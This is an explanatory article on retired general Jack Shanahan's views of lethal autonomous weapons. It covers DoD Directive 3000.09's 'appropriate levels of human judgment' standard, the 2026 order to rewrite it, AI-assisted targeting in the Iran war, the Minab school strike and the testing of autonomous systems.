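# Jack Shanahan on autonomous weapons, human judgment and DoD Directive 3000.09

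## Who Shanahan is and what the directive requires

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led two of the Pentagon's early efforts to bring artificial intelligence into the armed forces. He accepts, in principle, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving that attack. He relies on existing Pentagon policy to govern them, namely Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". He has been wary of formal arms control for military AI and emphasizes testing most.

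In 2017 Shanahan became the founding director of Project Maven, which applied machine learning to the surveillance video that US drones were gathering faster than analysts could watch it. Maven's software flagged objects for people to look at and did not release weapons, but in 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in the project. At the end of that year Shanahan took charge of the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was set up to spread AI across the Defense Department. The Pentagon adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, while he was there, and later wrote them into the directive. Shanahan retired the same year. He has since advised on and written about military AI, including as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

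### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive predates both of those jobs. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Israel's Harpy is a standard example. After a person launches it, the Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on that radar without anyone having selected it.

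Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, which means that a person can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects incoming missiles and fires at them while a sailor watches and can stop it. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it selects the targets itself.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's example is the "fire and forget" homing missile, which guides itself to an aircraft the pilot has chosen. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets on its own, rank the ones already chosen, and time the shot, provided the operator decides what to hit.

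The same missile could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on what its crew sends it to attack. It is semi-autonomous if the crew selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a missile sent to hunt for any tank of that model is autonomous. To count as semi-autonomous, a homing munition also needs tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

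The directive excludes several things, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion appears to leave out decision-support software of the kind Maven pioneered, at least where the software is not part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The Congressional Research Service points out that there is no settled international definition to borrow.

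### The human-judgment clause

The directive's best-known sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary has no entry for "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

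The surrounding provisions make the clause somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time frame and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must make clear which actions the person performs and which the machine performs, show the system's status, and give trained operators a clear procedure for turning functions on and off. The people who authorize or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

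None of this specifies when a person must exercise judgment. Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that the only radars in it belong to the enemy, draws a boundary, sets a thirty-minute limit and launches a Harpy-like weapon. Under the directive's wording, that could be enough judgment, even though the commander never sees the radar that the weapon destroys. The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, and much of it is a procedure for getting them approved. It also does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it and usually means that the weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack.

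Officials often describe the policy differently. In June 2026 an unnamed Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The statement is true if "in the loop" means only that somebody decides to activate the weapon, but that definition covers every weapon a person switches on, so it conveys little. The official also said, more defensibly, that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

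Critics share this confusion. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in the same article about what follows "once you allow AI to take humans out of the kill chain". The 2023 text already allows a weapon to select and attack a target without a further human decision, if the right officials have approved the weapon.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Those senior officials have to approve a weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the US military. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

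"Formal development" starts fairly late. For a major programme it begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product, and for others it begins after the preliminary design review. Laboratories and contractors can therefore do a good deal of research and early prototyping before anyone has to ask for approval. "Fielding" covers any operational use, including a prototype that troops use on real missions, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments.

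At the earlier review, the officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that plans for testing exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must verify that tests have assessed how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

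The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing.

A new version of an approved system needs a fresh review at both points if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside what the officials approved. This requirement matters for software that developers retrain often, and the directive has no measure of "substantially".

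Four groups of weapons do not need senior review, though they still go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel;
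- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

The Phalanx fits the second group. The Harpy fits none of the groups, because it is an offensive weapon that nobody supervises in the required sense. Every exemption for an autonomous weapon covers only materiel targets, so a new autonomous weapon that selects people as targets must go to the senior officials unless those officials obtain a waiver.

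In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior-review requirements. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for the waiver. The waiver applies only to the senior review, so the judgment clause, the testing rules and the separate duty to conduct a legal review stay in force.

It is hard to know how this works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the process, or any that did had received a waiver. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, the department would not comment on the review of any particular system. The review requirements are demanding on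 paper, but outsiders have no public series of decisions from which to judge how strictly reviewers have applied them. That is awkward for anyone who, like Shanahan, relies on the directive as the main safeguard.

### What changed in 2023

The January 2023 reissue made fewer changes than its timing might suggest. It held any AI in a weapon to the department's five ethical principles, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The reissue also created a working group of policy, legal, testing, acquisition and Joint Staff representatives to support the senior reviewers. It added a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review and specified when a modified weapon must be reviewed again. Where the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) refers to "manned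 and unmanned platforms", the new text distinguishes platforms by whether their operators are on board. One revision loosened the directive by adding an exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels.

The update kept the judgment clause and the two rounds of approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", as Inside Defense reported. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the working group would prepare the paperwork and the senior officials would still make the decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons, but agreed that the new version did not radically change the old one.

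The ethical principles are the addition closest to Shanahan's own work, and there is some recent evidence on how well Pentagon projects follow such commitments. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, 2021 guidelines that grew out of the ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

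Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The tenets also come from a memo that lacks the force of a formal instruction, while the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles. Still, the Pentagon division that helps teach project teams about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, and that shortage can make the requirement harder to follow.

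### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and required a review every year after that.

The order sets only general requirements for the update. The new version must reflect fast-moving AI capabilities, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and rigorous testing. The memorandum does not mention the human-judgment clause or senior review, so it does not require the update to keep or remove either.

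People who knew the directive well disagreed about how much to worry. Gallego (2026), writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. There was reason for suspicion, because the Arms Control Association recounts that earlier in the year the Pentagon had moved to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models and had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that the 2023 text had been an attempt to write something adaptable to new technology.

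A 13 August 2026 copy of *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense), still showed the text of 25 January 2023. Searches of public sources up to 2 December, three months past the deadline, found no newer version and no report that the Pentagon had missed the date. An unpublished revision is possible, but on the public record the judgment clause and the reviews are unchanged since 2023.

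The Pentagon is already expanding its use of these systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. In describing the planning memo, Vincent does not say how the directive's reviews would apply to what the command acquires.

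### The Senate's attempt to put it into law

A directive binds the Pentagon only until the Pentagon changes it, which gives some purpose to a set of provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The committee finished the draft on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text.

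As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the existing review process. It would also go further than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation, with a fail-safe route to manual control. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection. The department would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

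The committee still supports autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS observes that the draft doesn't specify what the required human judgment would look like, so the directive's vagueness would carry over into law. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

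The last firm report of the bill's progress is from mid-June, when the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The draft also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The 30 November planning memo that Vincent obtained still included the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for the new command, which suggests that at least that part of the bill had not become law by then.

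## What Shanahan means by appropriate human judgment

Shanahan has accepted lethal autonomous weapons more openly since leaving the military. In September 2019, while running the JAIC, he told an intelligence conference at Georgetown University, "I'm not going to go straight to 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'". He added that the military would use AI in its weapons to gain a competitive advantage, save lives and help deter war. He declined to start with lethal autonomous weapons, or perhaps only to start the discussion with them, but he did not rule them out.

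Breaking Defense's article on the talk, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, also contains a much stronger claim, that the final decision to use lethal force "will always remain in human hands". This is the reporter's description of the Pentagon's plans, not a quotation from Shanahan. The directive does not guarantee this if "final decision" means approving each target. A reader who attributed the line to Shanahan would conclude that he later reversed himself, which his quoted words don't support.

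In September 2025, Shanahan urged the Pentagon in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* to speed up plans to combine advanced AI with autonomous systems, from battlefield logistics to lethal autonomous weapons. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published the paper as advice for the next National Defense Strategy. Shanahan argued that China and Russia were committed to building such weapons, and that a war against either could involve thousands of machines, some of them operating without human intervention while under constant attack. He expected people's ability to intervene during operations to become "increasingly limited". He still supported developing these systems, but wanted much more thorough testing and training before they were used.

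In the paper, Shanahan wrote that the Pentagon has yet to work out how much of the decision to use force it can hand to AI before doing so "crosses an ethical line", and he did not say where he would put that line. He thinks machines cannot be made ethical, and he wants AI to help people make better-informed ethical decisions.

### The argument for a flexible standard

Shanahan does not appear to have commented publicly on the January 2023 reissue itself, so what follows is his defence of the directive in general. He has not set it out as a single argument either. Pieced together from the 2025 paper and from a June 2026 panel, Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, it goes roughly like this:

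1. The directive prohibits no autonomous weapon outright.
2. It attaches heavy conditions to weapons that select their own targets.
3. The right human role varies with the mission, the tempo of battle, the domain (air, land, sea and so on) and the maturity of the technology.
4. A standard that can vary with the case is therefore better than one that fixes the human role in advance.

Shanahan has stated the first three himself. The fourth is implied by his support for the directive.

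The first premise is correct, and Shanahan told the panel so "very upfront". Horowitz (2025) makes the same point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* and complains that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed a ban existed.

The second is harder to assess. Shanahan told the panel that the directive puts "significant constraints" on independent target selection, citing the two rounds of senior review. (His 2025 paper says those reviews also cover semi-autonomous weapons, although weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt.) Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, calls the reviews "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist" and thinks any weapon should be able to pass. Horowitz wanted to persuade officials that the process was no obstacle, while Shanahan was explaining to a foreign-policy audience that autonomous weapons are subject to rules even though they are not banned.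 Both descriptions could be accurate if the requirements already exist but are hard for an autonomous weapon to meet. Because the review decisions are not public, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

The third premise has the most support, and Horowitz's examples help show why. In one, a commander has already authorized force, and a pilot decides to fire a missile at enemy aircraft where jamming has cut communications. The missile then uses image-recognition software to find its target, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz sees two acts of human judgment here, both before the missile selects a target.

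In a harder example, a commander sends autonomous aircraft into an active war zone with permission to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft identify the bombers and fire without asking again. Horowitz would accept this if testing had shown that the software could recognize the right planes, and he would hold the commander responsible for the result. An autonomous tank would probably need far more supervision, because it could meet so many kinds of targets and circumstances on the ground. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, one with fewer things that a machine could confuse.

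A rule requiring a person to approve every target would treat the aircraft and the tank alike. It would also rule out the missile, which has no way to request approval.

### What "appropriate" leaves undecided

None of this settles how much judgment is enough, as Shanahan conceded on the panel. He said of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" that "you can parse that all day long", and pointed instead to the more specific restrictions elsewhere in the document.

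In a 2023 critique, Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what counts as an appropriate level of human judgment or who will decide. It also criticized the waiver for urgent military need and the secrecy about which weapons have gone through review. It would prefer firm prohibitions on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, both could be approved.

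The US government replies that the word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes how American diplomats argued this at UN talks in March 2026. They said that what counts as sufficient judgment depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city. The diplomats added that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling combatants from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions.

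That argument is good against a single fixed threshold but weaker against explaining how to choose the threshold for a given weapon. Courts apply flexible standards such as "reasonable care," but they publish their decisions, and after enough cases people can tell roughly what the standard requires. The Pentagon could keep the word "appropriate" and still publish the factors that reviewers weigh, or a few worked examples like Horowitz's.

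Human Rights Watch has a weaker case when it asks who decides. For a weapon that needs senior review, the reviewing officials judge the design, and commanders then decide how to use it. In his 2025 paper, Shanahan says the reviews should also define each system's operating envelope (the conditions in which it can be trusted to work) and set matching technical and procedural controls. He wants a similar framework for the commanders who will have to answer for using the weapons. If the Pentagon adopted this, the review would give "appropriate" a definite meaning for each weapon, though the public might still never see it.

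Informed readers disagree about some basic points, including whether humans must be able to override a weapon. The Lieber Institute commentary takes the US standard to require that commanders and operators be able to intervene and override the system when necessary, but Horowitz's missile doesn't allow this after launch. Shanahan's paper says that commanders must know "if and how" they can recall, divert or neutralize a weapon, and the "if" suggests that sometimes they can't.

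### Judgment and control

Shanahan told the panel that people often conflate the directive's standard with "meaningful human control", the phrase more common in international debate. He didn't explain how the two differ, but Horowitz's missile shows the difference. Its crew exercised judgment when they launched it but had no control over which aircraft it then selected, at least if control means being able to direct or stop an individual attack.

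According to Horowitz, the United States rejects "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many ordinary precision weapons receive. In a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he discussed the example of a radar-guided missile from the 1980s. A pilot fires it because he believes there is an enemy radar ahead. After flying some distance, the missile switches on its seeker and dives on whatever radar it finds, which Horowitz pointed out might be on top of a school. Militaries have accepted this for forty years. A strict control standard would cover those missiles as well as new AI weapons, and Horowitz considers this a flaw in the standard. A campaigner could respond that it is a reason to reconsider the missiles.

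The 2023 reissue removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told civil-society groups that the change was for "technical accuracy" and that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the word because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The argument continued at the March 2026 talks, where the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

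Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would not in itself make the rules clearer, because "meaningful" is hardly more precise. Shanahan and supporters of meaningful human control disagree about when the human decision has to happen. Shanahan's position allows it to come well before the attack, provided that people have set the conditions and limits within which the machine acts, while supporters of meaningful human control generally want it closer to the individual attack.

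### Fast targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested human judgment in a setting the directive barely covers. Much of the concern was about the Maven Smart System, decision-support software for targeting that grew out of Shanahan's old project and is now supplied by Palantir. Shanahan told the panel that Maven draws on about 170 information sources and that the military had integrated Anthropic's language model Claude into it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested how to carry out the attack.

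Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, and that separate policy and the law of war govern whether a person is substantively involved in a decision to use force. He worried more about tools like Maven than about autonomous weapons, because senior leaders may trust the software more than its reliability warrants, a tendency known as automation bias.

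Shanahan draws a similar line in his 2025 paper. He expects almost all decision-support systems to retain some human oversight, but says some weapons could have irreversible effects with little or no human intervention after release. He is stricter about people using Maven than about an autonomous weapon. When an audience member at the panel asked whether a person should check every site in a large bombing campaign, he answered, "Absolutely, positively, must be." That is compatible with his third premise, because a headquarters choosing targets has communications and usually some time, while a missile in flight may have neither.

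The time for human judgment depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targets have been identified and vetted by staff in advance. Dynamic targets appear during the fighting, such as a commander who comes out of a bunker. Shanahan said that in either case AI may help discover a target, staff then nominate it, and a senior officer, usually a three-star commander, decides whether to strike. For a dynamic target, the whole process may take less than ten minutes.

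Shanahan fears that the approval will become "rubber-stamping". He said that in every American war, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the prepared list. If software can supply them, the pressure on reviewers grows. In March he had warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). By June he doubted one of his old arguments for AI, that it would give targeting staff time back for proper review. He told the panel that he used to say this often, but "I'm not sure now", because the demand to do more had become so intense.

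The pace in Iran explains the worry. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was also on the panel, said that 1,000 strikes a day would leave about seventy seconds for each decision. The sum actually gives a little more:

- 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 1,000 strikes = about 86 seconds per strike
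- 38 days × 86,400 seconds ÷ 13,000 strikes = about 250 seconds per strike

The second line uses Feldstein's figure of 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in 38 days. Both lines assume that one reviewer works around the clock and takes the targets one at a time. A military headquarters doesn't work that way, so the 86 seconds is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on a target. Fifty teams sharing the first day's targets would have had about 72 minutes for each. Many of those targets were also on lists the military had compiled over years, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally review them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

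The figure is more informative about steps that can't be divided among several people. If a single commander has to approve every strike, adding analysts doesn't give that commander more time. Shanahan said that such a commander relies on the staff's work and that the conversations "may be very brief". Brief conversations could be reasonable if the staff have checked carefully, but if they haven't, the commander's approval adds little protection.

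The Lieber Institute commentary describes reports from Gaza that Israeli operators spent as little as twenty seconds on each person whom the Lavender system had marked as a target, with a reported error rate of 10 percent. The commentary acknowledges that Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones, but concludes that a flexible standard can erode into "nominal oversight" when the volume is high enough. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress warned in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped.

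### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

When asked about it in June, Shanahan said he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. He thought the site was a deliberate target from an existing database, that it had once been purely a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that people had failed to notice the school there. He also thought Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, probably had too few targeting experts. He assumed approval had come quickly because the site was on the standing list. He did not believe AI was the root cause.

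Reporting from March supports much of this. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry found officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, not AI. According to Just Security, the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016 and gained public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls, but the agency still coded it as part of the military installation.

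Later reports complicate Shanahan's account. An American analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of US press reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* likewise describes a missed note and systems that did not communicate. A CNN story that the local broadcaster KEYT carried in July says that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. If so, the problem was partly a decision to go ahead despite a known risk, which is worse than the oversight Shanahan described.

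Second, AI may have contributed. According to the September reports, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. On the panel, Shanahan had hoped that future AI might flag such problems, for instance by noticing that Google Maps showed a school. If the reports are right, some Central Command staff already expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

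Shanahan's reading may still be right, because a contributing cause is not necessarily the root cause. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus also thinks a person made the final decision, though it cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) found that military leaders had held off on ordering the usual review of the intelligence.

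Senior review under the directive would not have prevented the strike, because the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at coordinates that officers had supplied and did not select its own target. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack might not have helped either, since a person apparently did approve this one. The approval did not include a check on the age of the information behind it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up that type of error.

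## Testing as the main limit on autonomy

Shanahan accepts autonomous weapons as long as they do on their own only what tests have shown they can do. Under that rule, a commander might let a drone hunt for radars over open desert, where testers have flown it many times, but insist on approving each shot near a town, where they haven't. The directive does not set the human role in advance, so much of the case for trusting the directive depends on how good the tests are.

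Shanahan was already arguing this way in 2019, in the Georgetown talk that Breaking Defense covered. He said the United States differed from Russia and China in its "real rigor in test and evaluation, validation and verification" before fielding anything that could put lives at stake. As an example, he said the military might put AI in a small quadcopter to help troops clear a cave, and prove that it worked before building it in quantity. He offered no evidence about how Russia or China test their weapons, so the remark is better evidence of the standard he wanted for the United States than of any difference between the countries.

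In that talk, Shanahan said the US military had carefully tested every technology it had ever used. Six years later, in his lifecycle paper, he described testing as work the Pentagon still had to organize. This work is usually called TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in realistic conditions. If the specification called for recognizing tanks in daylight and the enemy moves its tanks at night, the software could pass verification but fail validation.

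### What the 2025 paper demands

The paper's central demand is that the Pentagon "prove—not just assume" that autonomous systems will perform as intended, long before it deploys them and even longer before it removes people from the process.

Shanahan wants testers to try the hardware, software and AI together as well as separately. A camera may work in the lab and an image-recognition model may score well on a set of photographs, but the combination may fail when the camera is shaking on a drone at full speed. He wants these tests to match expected operations as closely as possible. Because testers can't stage a full war, he also calls for detailed simulations and "digital twins" (software copies of physical systems). He wants the Pentagon to modernize its test facilities faster, too.

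A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, which is one reason to want independent red teams, whose job is to fool or break the system. Shanahan would make red teams standard practice because the systems have flaws of their own and enemies are certain to attack them. He expects each side to keep finding ways around the other's countermeasures. If he is right, a test result can go out of date when the enemy changes tactics, even if the weapon itself has not changed.

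He also wants the Pentagon to give human readiness levels, which rate how ready a system is for the people who must use it, the same weight as technology readiness levels, which rate how mature a technology is. Shanahan writes that in earlier weapons, constant human intervention made up for poor human readiness. An autonomous weapon gives its operators fewer chances to intervene, so a confusing display or a badly trained crew matters more before launch.

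Another rule is that units should never use advanced AI for the first time in combat. They should try it beforehand in training, exercises and wargames. Shanahan doesn't define "field to learn", one of the paper's six priorities, and it may conflict with this rule. It is compatible if it means giving troops early versions to use in exercises, but not if it means learning from real missions.

The remaining demands are limits on use, namely operating envelopes set by the senior reviews and known means of recall. Shanahan attributes the recall rule to the directive, but the directive's closest requirements are for switching off functions and systems that behave in unintended ways.

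The paper doesn't put a number on proof. The directive leaves that to others too, making the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A standard piece of statistics gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a weapon goes through *n* independent trials without attacking anything it shouldn't. Testers can then be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below the value of *p* that solves

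(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

Showing an error rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing one below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. These figures hold only if the trials resemble the war the weapon will be used in. No military is likely to fire 3,000 expensive missiles in tests, so most of the proof has to come from simulation, and its reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

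### An armed vehicle out of contact

At the June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel, an audience member asked about underwater vehicles that cannot report back before they have to make a decision. Shanahan had worked with a subcommittee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that spent more than a year on this scenario. He did not say the vehicle was armed, and the directive doesn't cover unarmed ones. But the case would be a good test of his position if the Navy armed the vehicle with torpedoes and sent it to patrol a set area of sea for a month, attacking any enemy submarine it found.

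Nobody can supervise a submerged vehicle that hunts enemy submarines, so it fits none of the directive's exemptions and needs senior review unless that requirement is waived. Testers would have to show that it stays within its area and time limit, and that it recognizes enemy submarines and ignores everything else, even when the enemy uses decoys. If it can't complete an engagement within those limits, the directive requires it to stop, because it can't get more input from an operator while submerged. The software must therefore detect when it is in a situation it can't handle. This is hard to test because the most important situations are those nobody anticipated.

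Shanahan told the panel that any AI model drifts as it receives new operational data, and that the military should assume it will need regular updates. Drift can occur without any change to the software. If engineers trained the model on sonar recordings from one sea, it may become less accurate in water with different temperature layers, or around a type of fishing boat that was missing from the recordings. The test results from before launch then describe the vehicle's performance less and less accurately.

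Shanahan called sending updates to a submerged vehicle "one of the most difficult challenges". He said that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is working on this under Project AMMO, and that one option is for the vehicle to surface and make contact.

An update also raises the question of whether the old test results and approvals still hold. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires further changes to go through appropriate testing, to make sure that critical safety features still work. A new senior review is necessary only when the weapon differs enough to fall outside what officials approved. Applied to the submarine hunter, the rules might work out like this:

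| Change | More testing? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the sonar software on more recordings of the same submarines | Yes | Probably not, unless it behaves very differently |
| Engineers add a mode in which the vehicle waits on the seabed | Yes, with extra tests of the new mode | Depends on how far the mode departs from the approved mission |
| The Navy adds surface ships to the target list | Yes | Very likely |
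| The Navy sends the unchanged vehicle to a crowded strait | Yes, if the old tests did not cover such waters | Likely, if the approval did not cover such waters |

Drift without an update is harder to handle. The directive requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, but the Navy can't do this while the vehicle is out of contact. It could shorten the patrol so that the vehicle returns before its test results are badly out of date. Somebody would still have to check the vehicle on its return, and some officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey could not say whether anyone would monitor their systems.

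### Weapons that affect one another

The vehicle is only one machine, but Shanahan's paper also warns of "emergent behaviors" and cascading risks when many different autonomous systems share a network. For example, one drone's mistaken report might send a second to investigate, and a third might treat the second's movement as confirmation, even if each drone had passed its own tests.

The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but the number of possible combinations of machines grows quickly. Twenty types of machine make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. If each type is in service with three versions of its software, the 190 pairs become 1,710. Testers can pick out the riskiest combinations and simulate many of the rest, but they can't try them all. Shanahan expects future swarms to adapt in real time without a central controller, so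 two runs of the same test may not produce the same behaviour.

Tan also says the directive's wording, which focuses on the weapon system, may become harder to apply if autonomy lies in a network of connected platforms instead of in any one weapon. Senior officials could then approve each drone without anyone approving the network as a whole.

Shanahan does not claim that testing will solve all these problems. He lists emergent behaviour as something the Pentagon needs to understand better. He is blunter about three other difficulties, which he calls the control, black-box and accountability challenges. He says they are "persistent features of the technology" and that nobody will solve them once and for all. If so, testing has to continue for as long as a weapon is in service. It may also be impossible to produce convincing evidence for some networks. His rule would then seem to require the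 military to withhold autonomy from them, even if a rival did not. The paper urges the Pentagon both to speed up and to prove that its systems work, but doesn't say which should come first when it can't do both.

### The Anthropic dispute

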